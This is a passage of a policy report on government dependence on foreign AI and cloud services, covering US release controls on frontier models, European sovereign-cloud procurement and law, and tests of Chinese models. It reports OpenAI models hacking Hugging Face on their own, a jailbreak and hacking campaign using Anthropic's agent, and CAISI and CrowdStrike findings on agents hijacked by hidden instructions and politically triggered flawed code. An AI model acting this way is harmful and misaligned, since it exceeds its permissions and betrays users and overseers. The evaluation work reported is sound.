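The Trump administration had already started on a less drastic method. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, the president signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and would help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out this process authorises a mandatory licence.

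On 26 June, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said this arrangement should not "become the long-term default", RANE (2026) reported. The administration cleared a wider release on 8 July.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

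On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order, issued the same day, that tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the process. The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems on their own, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face two months earlier.

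According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so nobody can enforce them in court. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies now have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors and until 31 January 2027 to have minimum standards for their internal controls. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the four officials leading the task force that oversees the accord.

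| Arrangement | What it tells a government buyer | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Early-access framework | US officials may have tested the model's cyber abilities before release | Which models they tested, how, and what they found |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Selected organisations used the model for about two weeks first | How officials judged the partners, and what the partners found |
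| Anthropic's June promises | Commerce accepted the safeguards on 30 June | The detailed terms, and what would make Commerce act again |
| September accord | An outside auditor should check that the developer's controls work | The standards the auditor will apply, and whether customers will see the results |

None of the four covers continuity of service. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The reviews tested the safeguards thoroughly (Anthropic counts thousands of hours, including work by private testers), but the model became unavailable three days after launch. A foreign buyer may also lose a source of evidence. If the secret framework limits sharing with other governments, an ally's institute might not get to test the next model before the ally's ministries start using it.

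The accord could become the most useful of the four because auditors can inspect how a lab monitors its models in training, which an agency can't do. But under the accord, auditors report to the company's board, and the signers are setting the minimum standards themselves. A buyer who wants the reports will have to ask for them in the contract.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the administration's actions amount to a licensing system, although no single step creates a licence. The administration forced two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back its own release at the administration's request. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*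 had reached the same view the day after the shutdown, and reported that officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

A developer can't safely launch a model over the government's objection, so its position is much the same as it would be under a formal licence. There are still good reasons not to call the arrangement a formal licence. The executive order has a clause against licensing, GPT-5.6 was delayed by only 12 days, and the accord leaves the companies to check themselves.

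A proper licence, with published conditions, a decision deadline and a right of appeal, would help buyers more, because an agency could estimate how likely a model was to pass and to stay available. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments should review models with advanced cyber abilities before release. She proposes publishing the threshold that triggers a review and keeping the tests classified. Export rules long worked this way for encryption, and companies could look up the key length that needed a licence.

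### The case for national AI capability

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, say the June order showed that a theoretical risk was real. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and their companies make all fifty of the top-ranked models. Other countries mostly rent access. The order took effect within hours, while a government may need months or years to buy a replacement. Washington can also restore access selectively, as it did on 26 June, and could ask for political concessions in exchange.

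A country cut off from frontier models would still face attackers who can use them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in which its own coding agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used ordinary commercial accounts and lied to the model about their purpose. Other attackers can get access the same way, or use open-weight models with the safeguards trained out.

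The case against building a national frontier model is mostly about cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. Better methods pull the other way, since the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a fall of about 2.8 times a year. These figures give a rough idea of how far behind a smaller spender would be:

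t = ln(F / B) / ln(g × a)

Here t is the lag in years, F the cost of a frontier run, B the country's budget for its own run, g the yearly growth in frontier cost and a the yearly fall in the cost of matching an old model. A country that spends a hundredth of what the leaders spend would be two to two and a half years behind. If its budget then stayed flat, the lag would grow by about half a year every year. The formula leaves out limits on staff and know-how, which would lengthen the lag, and cheaper chips, which would shorten it a little.

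So a determined country can have an old model, but just to avoid falling further behind the leaders, it must raise its budget as fast as they do. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control where and how models run, but can't train frontier ones. The national programmes they review are consistent with this conclusion. About 70 per cent of the projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

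### Would the remedies have worked in June?

Woodward and Rogoyski's first recommendation is that states negotiate guarantees of access, much as they do for energy supplies, with published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. The exemption of 26 June shows what such a guarantee would need. Lutnick approved named organisations along with their foreign staff, so Anthropic could check accounts rather than users' nationalities. If allied agencies had been on a list like that on 12 June, Anthropic could have left them connected. But Washington controls the list and can change it. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves cite Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built during the years when the United States could deny others its GPS signals, despite decades of alliance. That example counts against relying on guarantees alone.

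A government can also run models in its own data centres, at an estimated cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This would have kept some model running in June, though not Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. A ministry might license a private copy of a closed model, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. But Lutnick's order covered transfers as well as exports, so the ministry could not have received the next version, and its lawyers would have had to decide whether it could keep using the one it had.

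Open-weight models offer the best protection against an order like the one in June, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. In Anthropic's own tests, an open-weight model reproduced what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. But the best open models still trail closed ones on harder attacks, as British and American evaluators found with Kimi K3 in July. Large models also need a lot of hardware, and Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators to run it. By July there were reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough machines to run them, and practise switching over. Their advice to use two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, is harder to follow, because for most American allies the second country would be China.

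Small states could pool their money for shared computing centres. A regional centre already running open models would have helped in June in the same way as a national one, at a lower cost to each member. Such a centre would not help much with training, since Europe's planned "gigafactories" are to have about 100,000 chips each, compared with about 550,000 in Musk's Colossus 2. It would also still need American exports to expand, because American companies design the chips, and its members would have to agree on who gets capacity in an emergency.

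Governments would have needed skilled people at once to judge whether the jailbreak was serious, pick a replacement model and check its work. Britain could do this because its testers already knew Fable 5, but most ministries could not. Training more specialists is slow, and many leave for countries with better computers. The June order gives governments an argument for bringing some home, since it briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they had helped to build.

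Basic cyber security would have reduced the harm from losing access to the models, though it would not have restored access. The attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on these basics almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. Microsoft's backlog of flaws found by Mythos supports their view. An organisation months behind on its patches would have lost little if the model had stopped finding new flaws for 18 days.

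### Objections

Woodward and Rogoyski consider the objection that controls on software always fail. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but it spread anyway, and by 2000 the government had largely given up the restrictions. They reply that controls can fail slowly, and that a country without the best models for a year or two suffers real harm. This is a fair answer, but it depends on a wide gap between open and closed models, and they admit that the gap is narrowing.

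If AI's cyber abilities level off, an older national model would stay good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome this but wouldn't plan on it. British tests found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, at about £65 an attempt.

Last, June may have been a one-off. Access came back within weeks, and American labs earn a growing share of their money abroad, which gives them a strong reason to fight another order. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The GPT-5.6 case supports them only in part. The government did intervene again within two weeks, but its request only delayed a new model and took nothing away from existing customers. A ministry deciding what to buy can wait for a delayed model, though it goes without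 some capability in the meantime. A withdrawal can stop work that its staff have already handed over to the model. So far, a withdrawal has affected a model only three days old.

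## Europe's attempt to buy cloud services beyond foreign control

European governments were worried about American control well before the June order, because they rent much more than AI models from American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there. With 70 per cent of the market held by one country's companies, the effective number of supplier countries is at most about two (1 / 0.7² ≈ 2.04), however many small providers there are.

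Many governments want a sovereign cloud, a service over which foreign governments and companies have little or no legal or technical control. They fear that an American order could force a provider to hand over their data or stop serving them. A safeguard against one of these risks often does not protect against the other.

### Orders to hand over data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails on a Microsoft server in Dublin. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that it had no force abroad. Congress passed the act while the case was before the Supreme Court. It requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. *Cloud*, an article on a German technology site, reports that the University of Cologne advised Germany's interior ministry that this includes data held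 in EU data centres.

The CLOUD Act is narrower than its reputation suggests. To get the content of messages, prosecutors normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime. A provider can object that obeying would break foreign law, but the Act's own procedure for such objections covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, and the EU has none. American intelligence agencies use a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each target. Section 702 is the greater risk for a ministry worried about spying.

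In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without the French authorities' consent. He said under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. Any American company's lawyer, answering honestly, would have had to say the same. The answer was useful to buyers because it showed that a promise to store data in Europe doesn't determine who can demand that data.

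Amazon responds to such worries by reporting how many requests have led it to give the American government content that a business or government customer stored outside the United States. It says there have been none since it began reporting the number in 2020. This suggests such disclosures are rare, though only Amazon can check the number.

### Orders to stop serving a customer

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's investigations of Israel and of American personnel, and named its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target. American companies may not provide services to someone on a sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

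Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped serving the court itself. The two accounts are compatible. Microsoft's wording leaves open whether its own staff or the court's disconnected him. That matters for blame but not much for a buyer, because either way Khan lost his email as a result of an American order that no European authority could overrule.

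In September 2025 Reuters reported that Washington was considering sanctions on the entire court, which would have obliged Microsoft to cut off everyone there. A month later the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software on its roughly 1,800 workstations with openDesk, an open-source suite assembled by a company the German government owns. Changing software doesn't protect people from the other effects of sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom Washington sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

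### Four designs for a sovereign cloud

| Design | Against an American order for data | Against an American order to stop service |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud in European data centres | No protection | No protection |
| The same, with keys that the customer holds | Protects stored data, but not data in use | No protection |
| American software that an independent European company runs | Strong protection | The service keeps running, but updates may stop |
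| European provider with its own software | Strong, unless the provider also does business in the United States | Strong for the running service, weak for new chips |

Local data centres keep the machines out of reach of foreign search warrants and make it easier to follow European privacy law. They don't help against the US CLOUD Act, which applies to data a provider controls, wherever it is stored. An engineer in Seattle may also be able to administer a server in Frankfurt.

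Cloud providers routinely encrypt stored files (encryption at rest), but they often hold the keys as well and can decrypt a file if a court orders them to. Under external key management, the customer keeps a master key in a device on its own premises. The cloud locks each file with a separate data key and stores that data key only in a form the master key can unlock. When a cloud service such as email needs a file, it sends the locked data key to the customer's device, which unlocks it and sends it back. The customer can refuse, and it has a record of every request.

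Keeping the encryption keys on the customer's own device doesn't protect a file in use, because mail search and AI models work on plain text. Someone acting under an order could request the key and copy the decrypted text from the memory of the provider's machine, and the customer's device couldn't tell that request from an ordinary one. A customer can instead encrypt files before uploading them and never release the key. This works well for backups but rules out search, shared editing and AI, because the provider has only scrambled data.

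Confidential computing, which uses the sealed chips mentioned in the opening section, narrows this gap. The processor encrypts its own memory and sends the customer signed proof of which program it is running, and the customer releases the key to its data only if the proof is right. But in October 2025 academic researchers extracted the secrets behind such proofs from Intel and AMD machines with a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. The attack needs physical access to the server, which a cloud provider always has.

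None of these keys keeps a service running. If a provider cuts off a customer, the customer still has its keys but can't reach its files. A customer also loses access if its own key device breaks.

Having a European company operate the cloud addresses more of the problem. S3NS, controlled by the French defence company Thales, runs a cloud on Google's software, and Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, does the same with Microsoft's. Google can't hand over data it can't reach. The weak point is the software updates. European staff can inspect an update before installing it, but they would struggle to find a well-hidden function in millions of lines of code. If Washington banned further deliveries, the cloud would keep running on the last version it received, but any flaw found later would stay open until the Europeans could write their own fix.

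Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon put the service under separate German companies, whose staff live in the EU and have their own copy of the source code, so that the service can run if its links to the rest of Amazon fail. This protects well against a technical cut-off, but Amazon still owns the companies, and an American court could well decide that Amazon controls their data.

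A provider with its own software and a European owner is the safest of the four, but European ownership doesn't put it beyond every foreign court. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. Amazon points out that the US CLOUD Act likewise applies to any provider with enough business in the United States, wherever its head office is.

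### The Commission scores its own suppliers

In October 2025 the European Commission put these distinctions into a tender for cloud services for the EU's own institutions. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) rates bidders on each of eight objectives, using Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEAL) that run from SEAL-0, exclusive foreign control, to SEAL-4, complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. SEAL-2 allows material foreign dependencies if EU law applies and is enforceable. SEAL-3 limits foreign parties to "marginal control".

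Bidders had to reach SEAL-2 on every objective. The Commission also gave each a sovereignty score, which counted towards the quality mark:

Score = sum over the eight objectives of (points earned / maximum points) × weight

Supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 per cent. Strategic control, operations and technology have 15 per cent each, while law, data and AI, and security have 10 per cent each, and environmental sustainability has 5 per cent. A bidder that scored zero on law and full marks on everything else would still get 90 per cent, but the minimum level required on each objective would prevent it from winning a contract. The Commission gave law a low weight because the tender already contained other legal safeguards.

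In April 2026 the Commission chose four groups of suppliers. Their contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty*. That is up to about €30 million a year for all the EU institutions that use them. Three groups reached SEAL-3: Post Telecom of Luxembourg with OVHcloud and CleverCloud, the German company STACKIT, and the French company Scaleway. The fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses S3NS's Google-based cloud, and its partners include the French model provider Mistral.

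The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes SEAL-3 services as "immune from supply chain disruption from non-EU third parties". That claim goes further than the framework, which allows some foreign control at that level. The servers' advanced chips also come from abroad. None of the four reached SEAL-4, which requires a European supply chain "from chips to software". The evidence for the ratings was also fairly thin, since the Commission relied on bidders' questionnaire answers, their supporting documents and public information.

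Still, the tender gave other buyers something they could copy. The Dutch government has since signed a framework agreement with STACKIT, and Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have put sovereignty requirements into their own purchases.

### A security certificate without sovereignty

The EU had tried for years to address foreign control of cloud services through a security certificate. In 2019 the Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design one. Drafts from 2022 reserved the highest grade for providers that were immune to foreign law and had their headquarters in the EU. The model was France's SecNumCloud label, which limits non-European shareholders to 24 per cent of a provider individually and 39 per cent collectively.

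France, Italy and Spain supported the ownership rules. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and others objected that the rules would shut out the providers their own agencies and companies used, and that ownership was a political matter that didn't belong in a technical certificate. In March 2024 a new draft of the certificate dropped the rules and asked providers only to disclose where they kept data and which laws applied to them. European companies including Airbus and OVHcloud protested, and the certificate stalled.

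Both sides had a good argument. The Microsoft key theft of 2023 had nothing to do with ownership, and a European provider could have made the same mistakes. But a provider can pass every technical test and still have to obey an American order, so a "highest" grade that ignored foreign law would have misled buyers. In its proposed law, the Commission now treats technical security and sovereignty separately. It calls the certificate unsuited to sovereignty concerns, creates separate levels to handle them, and says work on the certificate will resume.

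### The proposed law

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would make sovereignty levels compulsory in public purchasing across the EU. *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the detailed criteria. Each level adds criteria to those of the level below.

| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
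| 1 | Data and infrastructure in the EU | 70% |
| 2 | Measures that prevent foreign access and foreign shutdown; all support from within the EU | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider; staff who are EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control over how the software develops | 1% |

Providers would declare their own compliance with level 1. That level would still exclude some companies, because a foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country doesn't require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule. For the higher levels, an independent auditor would check the service and review it every year. The provider would choose and pay the auditor, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP. The proposal bars fees that depend on the result, but auditors would still have an incentive to please providers in order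 to be hired again.

American companies could sell at level 1 without much trouble. For level 2, they would have to show that the US government could neither read the data nor interrupt the service. The Irish law firm William Fry, in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, expects that this could mean ring-fencing their European operations to a significant degree. An American lab would find it very hard to meet level 2 with a model it serves from its own machines, because the June directive interrupted that kind of service.

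The Commission could admit companies from a foreign country to level 3 if the country meets six conditions, one of which is that it has no power to make providers disrupt their service. The German news site netzpolitik.org thinks American companies could qualify, while the law firm William Fry thinks the CLOUD Act in practice shuts out any American company acting alone. William Fry's reading fits the text better, but the Commission would make the decision, and Washington could put trade pressure on it.

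The criteria don't cover hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on American-designed chips. If the United States stopped exporting them, the cloud would keep running but couldn't grow. Level 4 might also be hard to meet with open-source software. A provider must show that no foreign company effectively controls the maintenance of its software, and American companies employ many of the maintainers of the open-source programs that clouds rely on.

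The proposal is still far from final. On 11 November Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report warning that the Commission's version would allow "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Under that version, the authority in a provider's home country would decide the provider's level, so a provider could settle wherever the authority is most lenient, although other countries' authorities could object. The negotiators also want critical private services to assess which level they need, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

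Parliament plans to vote in April 2027, and Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for final adoption. Governments would then have a year to assess which level each activity needs, and up to another year to move any that are on the wrong service, so the first round of compulsory moves would finish in about late 2029.

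### What it costs

*EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) announces a study that puts the law's cost at six times the Commission's estimate, which implies that the Commission expected about €19 billion. The announcement comes from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, which would lose sales under the law. The Commission has its own reason to keep the estimate low. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if complying would cost it a disproportionate amount. This exception limits the total cost, but if many buyers use it, the law will have little effect.

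ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, argues that complete insulation from foreign control isn't realistic for the services that matter most, and that the 10 per cent of uses the Commission assigns to the top two levels may grow. The first point is hard to dispute for AI. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including those for AI. The Commission also doesn't expect to replace American models soon. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that Europe doesn't have to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it.

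Buyers also give up features. Amazon's sovereign cloud opened with about 90 services, compared with more than 200 in its ordinary cloud. The Commission rated the technical quality of all four of its chosen suppliers as high, but only for the services it had asked for. An agency that has built its systems on one company's specialised database would have to rebuild them to switch suppliers.

Security staff are harder to replace than features. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security, more than ten times OVHcloud's entire workforce. Microsoft still lost a signing key, and it has far more old software to defend, but a small provider has fewer people to watch for intruders at night or to repair a flaw that affects every customer at once. Small providers also have accidents. In March 2021 a fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg,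 and some customers permanently lost data because their backups were on the same site.

Microsoft argued in April 2025 that Europeans could have both its services and legal protection. It promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud operations, to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and to arrange for European partners to take over if it lost. The backup code and the partners are more valuable than the promise to go to court, because a lawsuit takes weeks at best, and in June Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

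### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft

The government of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which has about 30,000 employees, decided in April 2024 to replace Microsoft's office software with open-source programs. In six months of 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes, containing over 100 million emails and calendar entries, off Microsoft's mail system. Court staff complained of disruption during the move. By December 2025 nearly 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax offices had also switched from Word and Excel to LibreOffice.

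Dirk Schrödter, the state's digital minister, expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 against one-off costs of €9 million. Those figures leave out the time staff spend learning new programs. If each employee lost eight hours, at €50 an hour, that would cost another €12 million. The state would then be €6 million behind at the end of the first year but ahead before the middle of the second.

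These savings come from office software, which has decent free alternatives, and they are a poor guide to the price of renting AI chips from a European provider. The remaining 20 per cent of workplaces kept Microsoft's programs because specialist government software works only with them. The state was still working on those workplaces 20 months after its decision, so it would have missed the proposed law's 12-month limit.

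## Chinese models: barred from government devices, adopted for their price

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released R1, a model that rivalled ChatGPT and that the company said had cost far less to develop. People could use R1 through DeepSeek's app or its paid service, or download the weights. By early February, governments on three continents had barred DeepSeek from official devices. Since then, companies and at least one government programme have built products on Chinese models, whose weights they can run without sending anything to China.

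### Three ways to use the same model

DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to the company's own machines. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek keeps requests and uploaded files on computers in China (Insurance Journal, 2026). Amazon runs a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model in its own cloud, where customers' questions don't go to DeepSeek. Buyers with enough chips can also download R1's weights and run the model themselves.

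| Risk | Developer's own app or service | Weights hosted by another company | Weights on the buyer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Yes | Not to the developer, but the host can read it | No, if the buyer blocks outgoing connections |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Weak safeguards | The developer may add filters | The host may add filters | The buyer has to add its own |
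| Slanted answers | From the model and the developer's filters | From the model, unless the host changes it | From the model, unless the buyer retrains it |
| End to updates | The developer can change or end the service at any time | The host can drop the model | The copy keeps running, but new versions may stop |

Data can still leak from a careless buyer's own machines. Microsoft warns that attackers can hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files, which runs as soon as the model is loaded. Scanning for this kind of tampering is routine, but a behaviour that the developer trained into the weights is much harder to find and is present in every copy.

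### What the bans cover

Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on DeepSeek in late January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Taiwan, Australia and South Korea barred it from government use in the first week of February. In July, the Czech government banned all DeepSeek services across its public administration.

American states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek separately. Texas was the first state to act, on 31 January, with an order that also covered other apps linked to China, according to Government Technology. NASA and the Navy told their staff not to use DeepSeek. *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025) reported in March that Commerce Department bureaus had done the same.

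Most of these governments were worried about data, which is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app but a poor reason to ban its weights. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) announced an order for government bodies to remove all "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices. The order didn't apply to the public. The state of Victoria's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* then defined the term to include anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which, read literally, could include a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud.

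The Pentagon treated hosted copies differently. Some defence staff could still use DeepSeek's models through Ask Sage, an approved platform that doesn't connect directly to Chinese servers, according to Channel 8's *List of Countries and U.S. Entities That Have Banned DeepSeek*. This exception makes sense if the only danger is that files end up in China. A government that distrusts what DeepSeek trained into the model should prefer Victoria's rule, and should ask why its ban names only one Chinese lab.

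### The American tests of 2025

The US government published its tests of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after the first bans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so the results apply to the models without the filters in DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the results are out of date.

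For an office, the most important result is about agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in a message or document it reads while working for its user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in the same evaluation, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

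CAISI also used a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them and the American models with 8 per cent. This is a bigger problem for society than for the buyer, whose staff rarely want help with malware, though it would matter for a public chatbot.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates", so CAISI's political superiors clearly welcomed them. But CAISI has since published findings that favour a Chinese model. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed American models. Even so, the weakness found in 2025 seems to have been specific to DeepSeek's models at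 that time, and buyers shouldn't assume that every Chinese model has it.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose and asked for a working attack on a software flaw. Anyone who runs the weights can also remove the refusals.

### Code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether political content in a request affects the code that R1 writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the company took 50 programming tasks and varied whom the code was for in 121 ways, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts to R1 five times, and a second model scored how vulnerable the code was. A human analyst also scored 85 of the answers. Measured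 against the analyst's scores, the second model was right about vulnerable code 91 per cent of the time.

When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent of its answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 19 per cent when the prompt had no such description. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is a rise of about eight percentage points. A Western open-weight model in the same test produced vulnerable code in 16 per cent of its answers without the description, according to Lawfare.

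The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Each variation produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the starting rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in one or two of 120 comparisons. Chance is less likely to explain why mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet all made the code significantly worse. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, often after drafting a full plan in its reasoning.

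CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek did this on purpose. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which then makes its unrelated work worse. If so, most buyers will never notice, but an agency that writes software for a Taiwanese partner or a Uyghur group would be exposed to a flaw that ordinary coding benchmarks don't measure.

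### Slanted answers depend on language and host

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low and depended on the language. According to Ticong, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated them in 5 per cent of answers in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The gap was wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI. When CAISI tested it on a larger set of questions, it agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. An office that tests only in English will therefore miss most of the slant, which matters to a foreign ministry whose China desk works in Chinese.

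A developer's service can add filters on top of this, which buyers avoid if they run the weights themselves. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests to work with 50 accurate claims critical of China, for example about the violence at Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 18 per cent of these requests, compared with 96 per cent of harmless ones. Moonshot's own service rejected 55 of 200 such prompts for its newest model, Kimi K3, before the model could answer. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's service did the same to several questions about Taiwan, such as whether it is a country.

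Buyers who use a Chinese model on a Western cloud don't necessarily escape the slant in its weights, though the evidence on hosted copies is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China to R1 and to a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers stood out from the others, but those from the copy on Amazon's cloud did not. CAISI and CrowdStrike had both found slant in the downloaded weights, so Amazon's copy presumably differs in its settings, its instructions or the model itself. Results from one copy are weak evidence about another, so buyers have to test the copy their staff will use.

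### Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of what attackers could do with Kimi K3, the most recent official test of a Chinese model. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July.

One test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

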